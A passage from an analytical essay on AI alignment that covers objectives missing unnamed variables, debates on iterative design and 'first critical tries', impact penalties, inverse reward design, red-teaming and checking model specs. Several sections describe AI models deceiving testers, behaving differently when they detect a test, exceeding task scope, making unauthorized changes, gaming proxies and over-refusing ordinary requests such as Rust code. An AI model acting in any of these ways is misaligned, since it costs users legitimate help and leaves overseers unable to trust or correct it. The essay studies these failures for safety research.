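In other cases from the essay, neither foresight nor reaction prevents the harm. Suppose someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as promised, and its builder publishes the plans. The builder never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention this. Testing the generator as a power source doesn't reveal the danger, and by the time anyone discovers it, the plans have spread widely.

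Nobody foresaw this harm, but it was foreseeable under the definitions used for omissions, because a reviewer would have caught it by simply asking whether each design had a military use. Standard questions like this one, however, cover only the kinds of danger that people have already thought of.

Wentworth uses a story about a medieval lord to argue that having an AI suggest the questions would not solve the problem. The lord's enemy is making gunpowder by a process that looks to the lord like witchcraft. One AI warns him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places, and perhaps find holes in his defences. He knows too little to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could make some powder himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand, from an AI he has no particular reason to trust, to produce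 something that may blow up.

The lord might do better to get a pinch of the powder and light it. This would follow Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses, and it would settle the matter at little risk. The story is more convincing for dangers that have no small version, or where running the AI's test is itself the danger. Experts would not remove the difficulty either, because people who know little about a field are also bad at telling its good experts from its bad ones.

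Wentworth takes his most fundamental case, which concerns goals that people cannot yet state, from another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. A campaigner can find out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages. But trial and error will not help Bob work out whether electing Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to score the result. Similarly, a police force can learn by experiment how to reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any crime.

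People can often identify such a gap in advance. They know, for example, that reported crime is different from actual crime. It is harder to write down what is missing in a form that a system can optimize. A company with no measure of well-being might add users' reported satisfaction to a recommender's objective, but this may only replace one incomplete proxy with another.

### How far this supports anticipation

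Delay and irreversibility are good reasons not to rely on reaction, but they favour anticipation only if somebody can predict the harm. Unasked questions and uncheckable warnings also prevent prediction. The developer with a list of 200 possible omissions would lose 200 units by guarding against all of them, or 110 by waiting for the five harmful ones. Suppose a sixth harmful omission does 10,000 units of irreversible damage. If it is on the list, the developer still loses 200 units by guarding against everything listed, but 10,110 by waiting. If it is not on the list, the developer loses 10,200 units by guarding and 10,110 by waiting.

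Bostrom accepts that any list will be incomplete. His own list of ways humanity might go extinct includes "something unforeseen", because he thinks it would be foolish to assume that people have already imagined every significant risk. He also points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives a similar account of Chernobyl, though without citing documents. In this account, at least two people had independently worked out, in classified reports, how this type of reactor could explode under the conditions that later caused the accident. The authorities considered the technical fix too expensive and relied on a prohibition in the operating manuals, but the control room did not display the value operators needed to obey it.

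If that account is right, it also counts against Wentworth's assumption that people will probably fix the problems they can see. His argument is in any case about where to direct research. Even if every AI catastrophe would involve a breakdown of trial and error, such breakdowns could be rare.

### Whether careful iteration could still succeed

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) takes up Wentworth's reasons one by one. He asks whether a careful team could start with an AI of roughly human ability that accepts correction in familiar situations, and improve it step by step until it accepts correction in every situation. Alignment researchers call accepting correction *corrigibility*. Harms imagines thousands of copies of one model working together and reasoning in text that people can read, while specialists inspect their internal workings and set traps to catch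 misbehaviour.

Under these conditions, Harms thinks a sudden jump in ability is not certain, and watchful people might notice one and shut the system down. A partly corrigible system would search itself for faults and report them, making problems less likely to stay hidden. He is most worried that people do not know exactly what corrigibility is. Still, he thinks it is a simpler target than human values and that sceptical experts could check an AI's philosophical suggestions, especially if the experts read only paraphrases.

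This is a modest defence. Harms guesses that there is a 25 percent chance of disaster from capability jumps, 50 percent from deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent from confusion about the goal. Treating these as independent, he gets a probability of success of

$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.11.$$

Harms offers the figures as thinking out loud, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the three failures are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30 percent if the same careless teams would suffer all three, or zero if the failures tended to affect different teams. Harms agrees with Wentworth that the plan would probably fail, and calls it reckless, but disputes that anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

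In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected that training can reward a model for sounding as if it has searched itself for faults, but cannot directly reward the search. He thinks that people who use something easy to measure as evidence about something hard to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement. Harms compares the AI to a pupil learning algebra, who might pass one test by cheating or memorizing a few tricks, but harder questions and closer supervision make those explanations less likely.

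Wentworth's advice seems too strong. Users' stated preferences were a flawed guide in the Twitter study, but the researchers discovered the flaw by also measuring which political side's tweets the new ranking removed. Harms acknowledges that the comparison with algebra also has a weakness, because an examination shows what pupils can do but reveals much less about what they want.

### One critical attempt and many earlier ones

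Much of the argument about learning from failure concerns the phrase "first critical try", which Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses for the first attempt to align an AI so powerful that failure would be fatal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on that attempt, but he rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He said Yudkowsky often confused the two claims.

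Yudkowsky answers in his 2026 post that the question is whether they will have learned enough. His example is Mars Observer, a probe NASA launched in 1992. NASA had flown earlier probes, understood the physics and had spent years preparing, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, accumulated during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could not fully reproduce those months on Earth. Yudkowsky expects the difference between today's AI systems and one that could kill everyone to be much greater than the difference between conditions on Earth and in space.

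In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, generally by working on lower-stakes problems that are similar enough to the real one. He also notes that a risk that allows no learning from failure is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical attempt because the water might contain a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. For AI, Carlsmith places the critical moment at the point where AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He suggests working to prevent any single system from reaching that position, although he thinks it would be harder to prevent a group of systems from reaching it together.

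The remaining dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. In comments on Yudkowsky's post, AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Sam Marks described this as a quantitative disagreement that the post does not resolve. They seem right, since Mars Observer and the moon landing show only that experience can fall short or be enough, and neither provides an estimate for AI.

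*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the gap may matter less than Yudkowsky thinks, because alignment methods need only carry over from each model to the next rather than cross the whole gap in one step. One critic replied that developers' own reports justify less confidence in the alignment of each new model, because their tests rely on the models being unable to hide misbehaviour. Small risks also accumulate. If methods had a 95 percent chance of carrying over at each of ten independent steps, the chance of their carrying over at all ten would be only about 60 percent. This calculation is too pessimistic if developers can recover from a failed step and learn from it, so the case for small steps depends on most failures being recoverable.

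### When small failures predict large ones

In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats the "first" in "first critical try" as a matter of degree. He contrasts the first rocket to reach orbit with a space capsule identical to ten that have already returned safely. An attempt is less of a first if developers have run realistic tests of very similar situations, and less critical if monitoring and backup safeguards would contain a failure.

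Small failures are most useful as warnings when the same cause will still operate at higher stakes. A model that forgets instructions during long runs, as OpenAI's did, could do more damage if it had greater responsibilities.

Low-stakes trials are much less informative about a system that can tell the stakes are low. Yudkowsky compares them to lending someone ten dollars to test whether they can be trusted with a billion, since even a thief has good reason to repay the ten. Kokotajlo makes the same point about engineering, noting that rockets and cars do not try to work out whether they are in a test. Marks had earlier suggested that AI systems may attempt deception before they are competent at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. This is plausible, but if developers simply penalize each clumsy attempt they catch, they may select for skilful ones, much as the executive's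 dashboard selected for silent errors.

Many omissions involve no deception, but even these may not produce a small failure to learn from. Optimizing the recommender's incomplete objective raises true utility before lowering it, so the objective would look successful in a short trial or one with a weak optimizer. Diversity and well-being begin to fall before utility peaks, but people will see this early sign of trouble only if they have already thought of measuring both.

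## The case for protecting variables that nobody has named

Anticipating omissions and reacting to harm both leave diversity and well-being unprotected until somebody thinks of them. A third approach is to make the system cautious about whatever its objective leaves out. The developer who guarded against all 200 listed omissions still lost 10,000 units to one missing from the list, and of the three approaches, only general caution could have prevented that loss. The argument for general caution starts from doubt that anyone could complete the list.

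### Why banning bad plans does not finish the job

An optimizer chooses a plan because it scores well. Banning that plan does not change what scores well, so the optimizer will probably choose the most similar plan that the ban does not cover. The article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an AI whose objective is human happiness.

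At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. Its programmers then make it more capable, which widens the range of plans it can consider, and giving people heroin turns out to score better than telling jokes. The programmers spot the plan before the AI acts on it and subtract 100 points for giving anyone heroin. The story continues like this:

| What the programmers penalize | The plan that then scores best |
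|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving people cocaine |
| Giving people any drug on the official list | Inventing a drug that is not on the list |
| Forcing any mind-altering drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs without consent | Advertising heroin so that people choose to take it |
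| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the rubbish again |

All seems well after the last ban, but the AI keeps growing more capable until the programmers can no longer edit its objective if it resists. The best plan under that objective is then to alter people's brains so that they produce enormous amounts of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies.

Let $U_i$ be the objective in round $i$ and $X_i$ the plan that scores best on it. People dislike $X_i$, so they subtract a penalty $P_i$ meant to rule it out, which gives $U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$. This works until the system can consider more plans. Its best plan is then some $X_{i+1}$ that differs from $X_i$ just enough to avoid $P_i$.

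The programmers in the story do better than most real programmers could. They catch every plan but the last before it does any harm, so all their patches count as anticipatory revision. Waiting for each plan to do harm would have led to more damage and much the same list of patches.

The organizers of a naval wargame had a milder version of this experience in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had found that warships could also serve as the fleet's fuel tenders and swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules to slow the swap. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was to have damaged ships sink themselves to keep the fleet agile.

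Arbital limits the argument to systems that search for whatever achieves a goal, in settings where people can neither check every plan similar to a banned one nor define exactly what they value. A ban on playing the centre square in noughts and crosses will work, because anyone can check that no other square has the same effect. Chess is far too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers do not have to keep patching it forever. A recommender's designers cannot check every alternative to a banned plan, and they have no exact definition of what people value.

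The Arbital article concludes that an AI should choose from kinds of plan that people have positively approved, instead of from every conceivable plan that isn't on a list of banned ones. In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano agreed that the patched design looks doomed, but doubted that reasonable people would build it. He thought they would avoid maximizing any explicitly defined goal. According to the reply to him, the disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will search a large range of options for the highest score. Today's language models don't fully match either the patched design or Christiano's alternative. Nobody writes happiness into them as a formula, but training favours whatever scores well, and developers add corrections for the faults they find.

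### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested making better use of the patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one. The robot could treat the bans as examples and work out what they have in common, instead of collecting a ban for every colour. It already has to generalise to some extent, since even a ban on breaking white vases must cover vases in other rooms and other lighting. Armstrong also hoped that a system given enough varied patches would infer prohibitions quite unlike any of them, such as one against imprisoning small children.

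A learner that prefers simple explanations should learn to protect the vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. It will go wrong when an unintended explanation is simpler than the intended one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the evidence as well as any account of what they want. Armstrong worried that a system might learn just to manipulate the person giving the patches. Arbital also gives a pessimistic account of learning from examples. "Poisonous" is a single word to people, but the set of molecules it describes has an extremely complicated boundary, and a handful of labelled examples will not be enough to learn it.

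Armstrong's idea looks better now than it did then. Language models learn ordinary concepts from huge amounts of text, and none of the leading ones would need a separate rule for blue vases. After Peng and colleagues retrained the jailbreak filter on one example from each family, it also blocked most altered versions. But a model can have the right concept and still not act on it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 50 of them the model went beyond the scope of its task, such as by searching a user's entire home directory for a file in one project, and in 38 it ignored an explicit instruction. These reports don't show how often agents fail, but they suggest that relying on the model alone isn't enough to enforce a rule, even one it understands well.

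### Holding everything else still

The most direct form of caution is *impact minimization*, which limits how much the system changes anything its objective does not mention. In their model of attributes competing for limited resources, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that can keep every unmentioned attribute exactly where it started. Write $s_{\mathcal J}$ for the mentioned attributes and $s_{\mathcal K}^{(0)}$ for the starting values of the rest. The person gives the robot the proxy

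$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J}) = U\big(s_{\mathcal J},\, s_{\mathcal K}^{(0)}\big),$$

which is true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen. Proposition 2 observes that in any state the robot can reach, the proxy then equals true utility, so every gain in one is an equal gain in the other.

If the recommender from the first section is not allowed to change diversity or well-being, it has to stop when the spare resources run out. Utility then stays at about 19.5, out of a possible 20, instead of falling to 14.1.

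The proof takes only one line because it assumes that the robot can hold unnamed attributes constant. A robot cannot deliberately do this for well-being if nobody has told it that well-being exists, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is a hard problem. Practical methods therefore need a stand-in for the attributes nobody has named.

One stand-in is the system's own ability to do other things. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the system a set of auxiliary goals that it is not trying to achieve. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe how it works. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the system could do on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let $a_0$ be a baseline action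 such as doing nothing. The penalty for $a$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|.$$

The system rescales this penalty, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$, and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward. A robot that smashes a vase becomes worse at every auxiliary goal that needs the vase intact, so it incurs the penalty even though nobody listed vases as valuable. Because the formula uses absolute changes, a robot also incurs the penalty for becoming much better at its auxiliary goals, which discourages it from acquiring resources it does not need. The hope is that actions with large effects on many arbitrary goals will usually have large effects on what people care about, and vice versa.

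Overman and Bayati adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing its auxiliary goals with scores from other models. In a text-based game, their version cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent and left reward about unchanged. But those other models scored stated concerns such as honesty and fairness, so the result is better evidence for this kind of penalty than for protecting things nobody named. The method controls how often violations happen over a long run, and Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

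### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Another way to be cautious is to doubt the objective. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not consider that the robot might meet lava, so her reward gives lava no sensible value.

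The robot begins with many possible true rewards, each a set of weights $w^*$ on features of the world. It assumes that the designer probably chose a stated reward $\tilde w$ that leads to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big).$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along a route $\xi$, the average is over the routes a robot would take in training under the stated reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then yields the probability of each true reward given the stated one.

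Training contained no lava, so the robot would have taken the same routes whether the reward valued lava at −10, 0 or +10. The stated reward is therefore no evidence for any of these values over the others. The robot plans for the worst of the rewards that remain plausible, so it treats lava as −10 and goes around it.

To test this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while lava made up 5 percent of the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. Both did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target. Sorting everything new into existing categories discards the information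 that shows it is new.

The method cannot tell a bad surprise from a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning that keeps the robot off lava would keep it away from a giant pot of gold, and they expected that robots would need to ask the designer about such cases. The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the possibilities the robot starts with. The method can work even if the designer forgot lava, but not if the robot's features cannot distinguish lava from grass.

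### Noticing that a variable is missing

A person's corrections can reveal that a robot's model is missing variables. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and its model includes the cup's height above the table but not its distance from the person. The person pushes the arm away from their body, which happens to lower the cup a little. If the robot assumes that every correction concerns a variable in its model, it will infer that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

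Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, prevent this false lesson by asking whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change. The robot first measures how the push $u_H$ altered the variables it knows. Next it calculates the smallest push $u_H^*$ that would have altered them by the same amount, and compares the two:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\right)},$$

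where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, seven for a seven-jointed arm. If the squared push was 12 and 10 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is 1.75, so the person was probably correcting something the robot knows about. If 2 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is 0.35, and they probably had something else in mind. From earlier examples of both kinds of push, the robot turns $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the correction is relevant. The lower that probability, the less it changes its objective.

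Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. They tried the new method and the standard one without being told how either worked. When the robot's model lacked the variable they were correcting, the new method brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they wanted (p = 0.001). When the model had the variable, the new method's extra caution made no significant difference.

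The robot learns only that something is missing from its objective, and only because a person noticed a problem and pushed it. The method is therefore more a safer way of reacting to problems than a substitute for reacting. A platform could perhaps look for an equivalent signal in complaints that no trade-off between revenue and engagement would explain.

Later work tries to find out what is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people who care about something tend to keep it steady. If someone demonstrates carrying coffee across a table and the cup stays upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that take the laptop into account. This recovered people's preferences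 better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when they compare possible behaviours. But the distance to the laptop was already on a list of candidate variables, which a language model had helped to narrow down. Such methods can only find neglected variables that are already on the list.

### Cautious compared with what?

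A system that limits its impact needs a baseline to measure that impact against. The starting state works as a baseline only if nothing except the system changes the world. A recommender required to keep well-being at its January level would have to counteract the effects of a November election, which is a larger intervention than anyone requested.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, met the same difficulty with text files. An AI agent edited a file, someone else then made a legitimate change, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy returned the file exactly to its starting state, but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions undid the agent's edit and kept the other person's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

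The usual alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been if the system had done nothing. That deals with the election, but it assumes that inaction is harmless, which is false for an agent that runs an electricity grid. Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires a baseline action that never causes a loss. Because their games offered no way to do nothing, they used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. Someone must already know what counts as a violation to identify that action.

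Planning for the worst case needs a reference point too. If one of two options is worth zero under every possible reward, the robot will choose it unless the other is better under all of them, and where to set the zero is usually arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, got substantially different results, and expected the right choice to vary from case to case. The average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

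### Measuring effects on things nobody listed

An impact penalty is itself a patch that an optimizer can work around, because any measure of impact misses some things and the damage moves to those. Suppose the recommender's measure covers diversity but not well-being. The system will hold diversity at its starting value of 6 and drive well-being to zero. Utility ends at about 17.3, compared with 14.1 under no protection and 19.5 under full protection, so a partial measure can still be well worth having.

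In office software, people can avoid the problem by listing what the system may change, much as Arbital recommends, and counting every other change as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models this way, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A check of the final result alone would have passed all of those successful runs. Many of their unauthorized changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked what the user meant. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change. This method works because the software records every change, but no log would show that a feed had made people lonelier.

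Asking another AI to look for side effects is more flexible but has been unreliable so far. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested ten AI judges on long computer tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled 77.7 percent of critical mistakes but only 24.1 percent of bad side effects, and two judges labelled no side effects correctly. The judges may have noticed some of the side effects but labelled them as another kind of mistake.

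Reversibility seems easier to judge, except when an action reveals information. OpenAI closed a public post by its long-running model, but others had already read it. Waghmare and Sufi rated how far people can undo the actions of 536 software tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more cautious. The disagreements were partly about whether to count outsiders who might have seen the change.

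### The changes that caution prevents

Suppose the recommender had started with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares already total 100, which leaves no spare resources, so a recommender that must leave diversity and well-being alone can do nothing. Utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible. Caution therefore sacrifices a lot of potential utility when improving some variables requires reducing others, but little when it doesn't.

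*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested three language models as agents and found that a policy of confirming changes first reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent, but also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that drop may be due to the benchmark, which does not simulate a full conversation after a model asks a question.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) blocked actions that an agent could not easily undo. Before each change, their program looked for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, scored the sequence by its weakest step, and vetoed the change if the score was below 0.8. Across six models and three kinds of simulated customer service, average task reward rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations. Most of the weaker models did better on airline bookings, but the strongest often did worse, and one model's reward on retail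 tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. This may be because a capable agent makes fewer mistakes, so more of the vetoes stop it from doing what the customer wanted. Task reward does not measure the harm that the vetoes prevented, so these figures do not show whether the caution was worthwhile. People also had to write the rules about which steps reverse which, so even this general protection needs someone to describe each new set of tools.

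Asking a person to approve risky actions is less drastic than blocking them, but the requests accumulate. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs, their safeguard would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per run. People who approve that many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can escape the trade-off by combining caution with regular revision. At each step, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot trades one for the other while holding the rest fixed. From the stuck position, the robot could first trade well-being for revenue until both reach 5, raising utility from 16 to 18, and then trade diversity for engagement until both reach 5, raising utility to the maximum of 20. But Neth's objection to interactive correction applies here too, because the person has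 to name diversity and well-being, and this kind of caution was supposed to work without that.

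## Red-teaming, harm forecasting and review before release

Caution can limit the damage an omission does, but someone has to identify what is missing before the objective can be improved. Before a release, developers can look for omissions by provoking the system, working out whom it might harm, or checking the text of its rules. They must then decide whether what they find justifies a delay. OpenAI's flawed April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached the public mainly because the company got this decision wrong.

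### Provoking the system

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. In the simplest form, people talk to a model and try to cause any failure they think might happen. A good human tester can notice something that isn't on any checklist, such as a change in tone. But there are few testers, and an afternoon of conversation won't show them how a model affects somebody who uses it every day for months.

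Red teams' findings also go out of date. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) describes traditional red-teaming as "often episodic", because a team may find serious faults in one version without anyone trying the same attacks on the next. The paper recommends turning each discovery into a test that developers can rerun on every version. Some of these tests need no human judgement. For example, if an AI agent reports using a tool, a program can check whether that action appears in the agent's log.

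Language models can also write the test requests, which allows testing on a scale people could not manage. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request asks for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The researchers added versions in which the user strongly favours one of the values, because these are harder to answer well. They then gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

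Another model placed each answer on a scale from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). If $r_i^{v}$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement over a request is

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^{v}, \dots, r_{12}^{v}\big),$$

the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divides the models more. Among about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

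The disputed answers revealed faults that the researchers had not specified in advance. Some models refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, and others refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust, apparently because it used a feature called "unsafe". The search was weakest for genuine biological and chemical risks, where a miss would matter most. The collection contains too few of them because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write dangerous ones. Because the values came from Claude's own conversations, the method is also unlikely to test anything that Claude never brings up.

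An automated auditor is an AI agent that investigates another model, choosing each question based on earlier answers. Measuring how well auditors work requires models with known faults, so *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the researchers planted. The study compared 13 sets of tools, and auditors succeeded most often with tools that examine only a model's replies, not its internal workings. This is encouraging for outside testers, who often have access only to the replies. The study is weaker evidence about omissions, because the researchers had to think of each behaviour before planting it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also finds that what an automated auditor uncovers can depend on the context it receives. An auditor may therefore find no faults partly because of how people briefed it.

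Red-teaming by people or machines works best on faults that appear in a single exchange and are recognizable as faults. It may miss a recommender that is slowly narrowing its users' feeds, because each list of posts can look acceptable when a tester checks it.

### Working out who could be harmed

Forecasting can begin from a description of a system, before there is a working version for red-teamers to test. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several tools that help designers forecast harms. AHA! uses a language model to generate examples of how a proposed system could harm particular groups of people. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, then summarizes and sorts them. While a developer is building a prototype, Farsight retrieves incident reports that resemble the developer's prompt and generates possible uses, affected people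 and harms for the developer to edit.

A language model can suggest harms that have never happened, but its suggestions aren't evidence that those harms are likely. An incident report shows that a harm can happen, but it may be of little use for a different product. Neither provides the probability and cost estimates a developer needs to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile.

RiskLens, which Tang and colleagues built, tries to pick out the past incidents that matter for a new product. Its collection covers 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. In the original version, the language model GPT-4o described each of them by eight features, including the technology, the field of use and the intended users. The relevance of incident $I$ to product $P$ is then

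$$\hat y(P,I) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8} \beta_i\, m_i(P,I) + \beta_{\text{text}}\,\mathrm{sim}(P,I) + b\Big).$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the two share feature $i$ and 0 if they don't, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar their descriptions are, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $\beta$ and the constant $b$. Of the eight features, a shared technology has the largest weight (1.18), and a shared mode of interaction, such as voice or text, has the smallest (0.49). The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents and scenarios of how something similar might happen to the new product.

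For a digital wallet called Fryda, RiskLens picked an incident in which users of Character AI, a chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations and account details. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions picked a dispute about an image generator's training data. Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 products kept out of training. GPT-4o, the judge, chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 percent, and 85.3 percent of the time on 150 products from a later period. After the researchers added 13 features, the figure was 91.4 percent.

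These results are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o also produced the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, so its preferences partly reflect how well RiskLens learned to reproduce those ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent of them, which is somewhat reassuring. The 91.4 percent isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because the judging criteria changed along with the features. More importantly, the study measured whether incidents seemed relevant, not whether the harms RiskLens suggested later happened or how many real harms it missed.

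Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience to plan a risk assessment before and after using the tool. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. But the study had no control group, and another hour of thinking with a different tool, or none, might also have improved the plans.

The participants' complaints may be the most useful result, because using the tool showed them important gaps in something designed to find omissions. The original eight features did not include vulnerable groups, national law or the safeguards a product already had. One participant pointed out that an incident about missing consent would not apply to a company that already obtained it. Comments like these led to the 13 additional features.

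### Checking the written rules

When developers write part of an objective as rules, they can check the text for faults, such as rules that contradict each other or situations that no rule covers. OpenAI publishes its rules in the *Model Spec*, a document describing how its models should behave.

Zhang and colleagues looked for both problems indirectly, on the theory that models trained on clear rules should behave alike. Three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. The judges found that all five answers violated it in 1.1 percent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 percent of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some of the latter cases involved conflicting or ambiguous rules.

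The study also found a clear omission in the rules, which gave the judges no basis for preferring a helpful refusal to an unhelpful one. When a user in a dangerous situation asked for instructions for building self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. The judges therefore passed all the answers, though only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

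Disagreement is an imperfect signal. The judges agreed with each other only about 70 percent of the time. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) adds that models may disagree because of differences in training or ability. A real contradiction can also go unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way.

Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text itself, using the August 2026 version of the Model Spec. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition $P$ under which it applies and a behaviour $Q$ that it requires. Two rules with equal authority are inconsistent if there is some situation $s$ in which both apply and no response could satisfy both:

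$$\exists s:\; P_i(s) \,\wedge\, P_j(s) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s),\, Q_j(s)\big).$$

The rules form more than 80,000 pairs, most of them unrelated, so the researchers sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 then examined each group five times. To report a contradiction, it had to describe a specific situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict.

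This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer's program asks only for a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Under one rule, the model should translate without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. In another case, a user describes putting their child at risk and then asks, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." A rule about politeness permits the reassurance, while a rule against flattery forbids it. OpenAI's Model Spec team responded positively to the report and began discussing the five cases internally.

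How the researchers prompted the model made a large difference. When they gave the same model the whole document and simply asked for contradictions, two versions of the prompt produced 9 and 16 candidates, all wrong. When they used the sorted groups but didn't require a supporting argument, the model produced 221 candidates, only three of them right. The full method cost about $56, or $11 for each confirmed contradiction, so these five faults were foreseeable at a reasonable cost, though nobody knows how many others the method missed.

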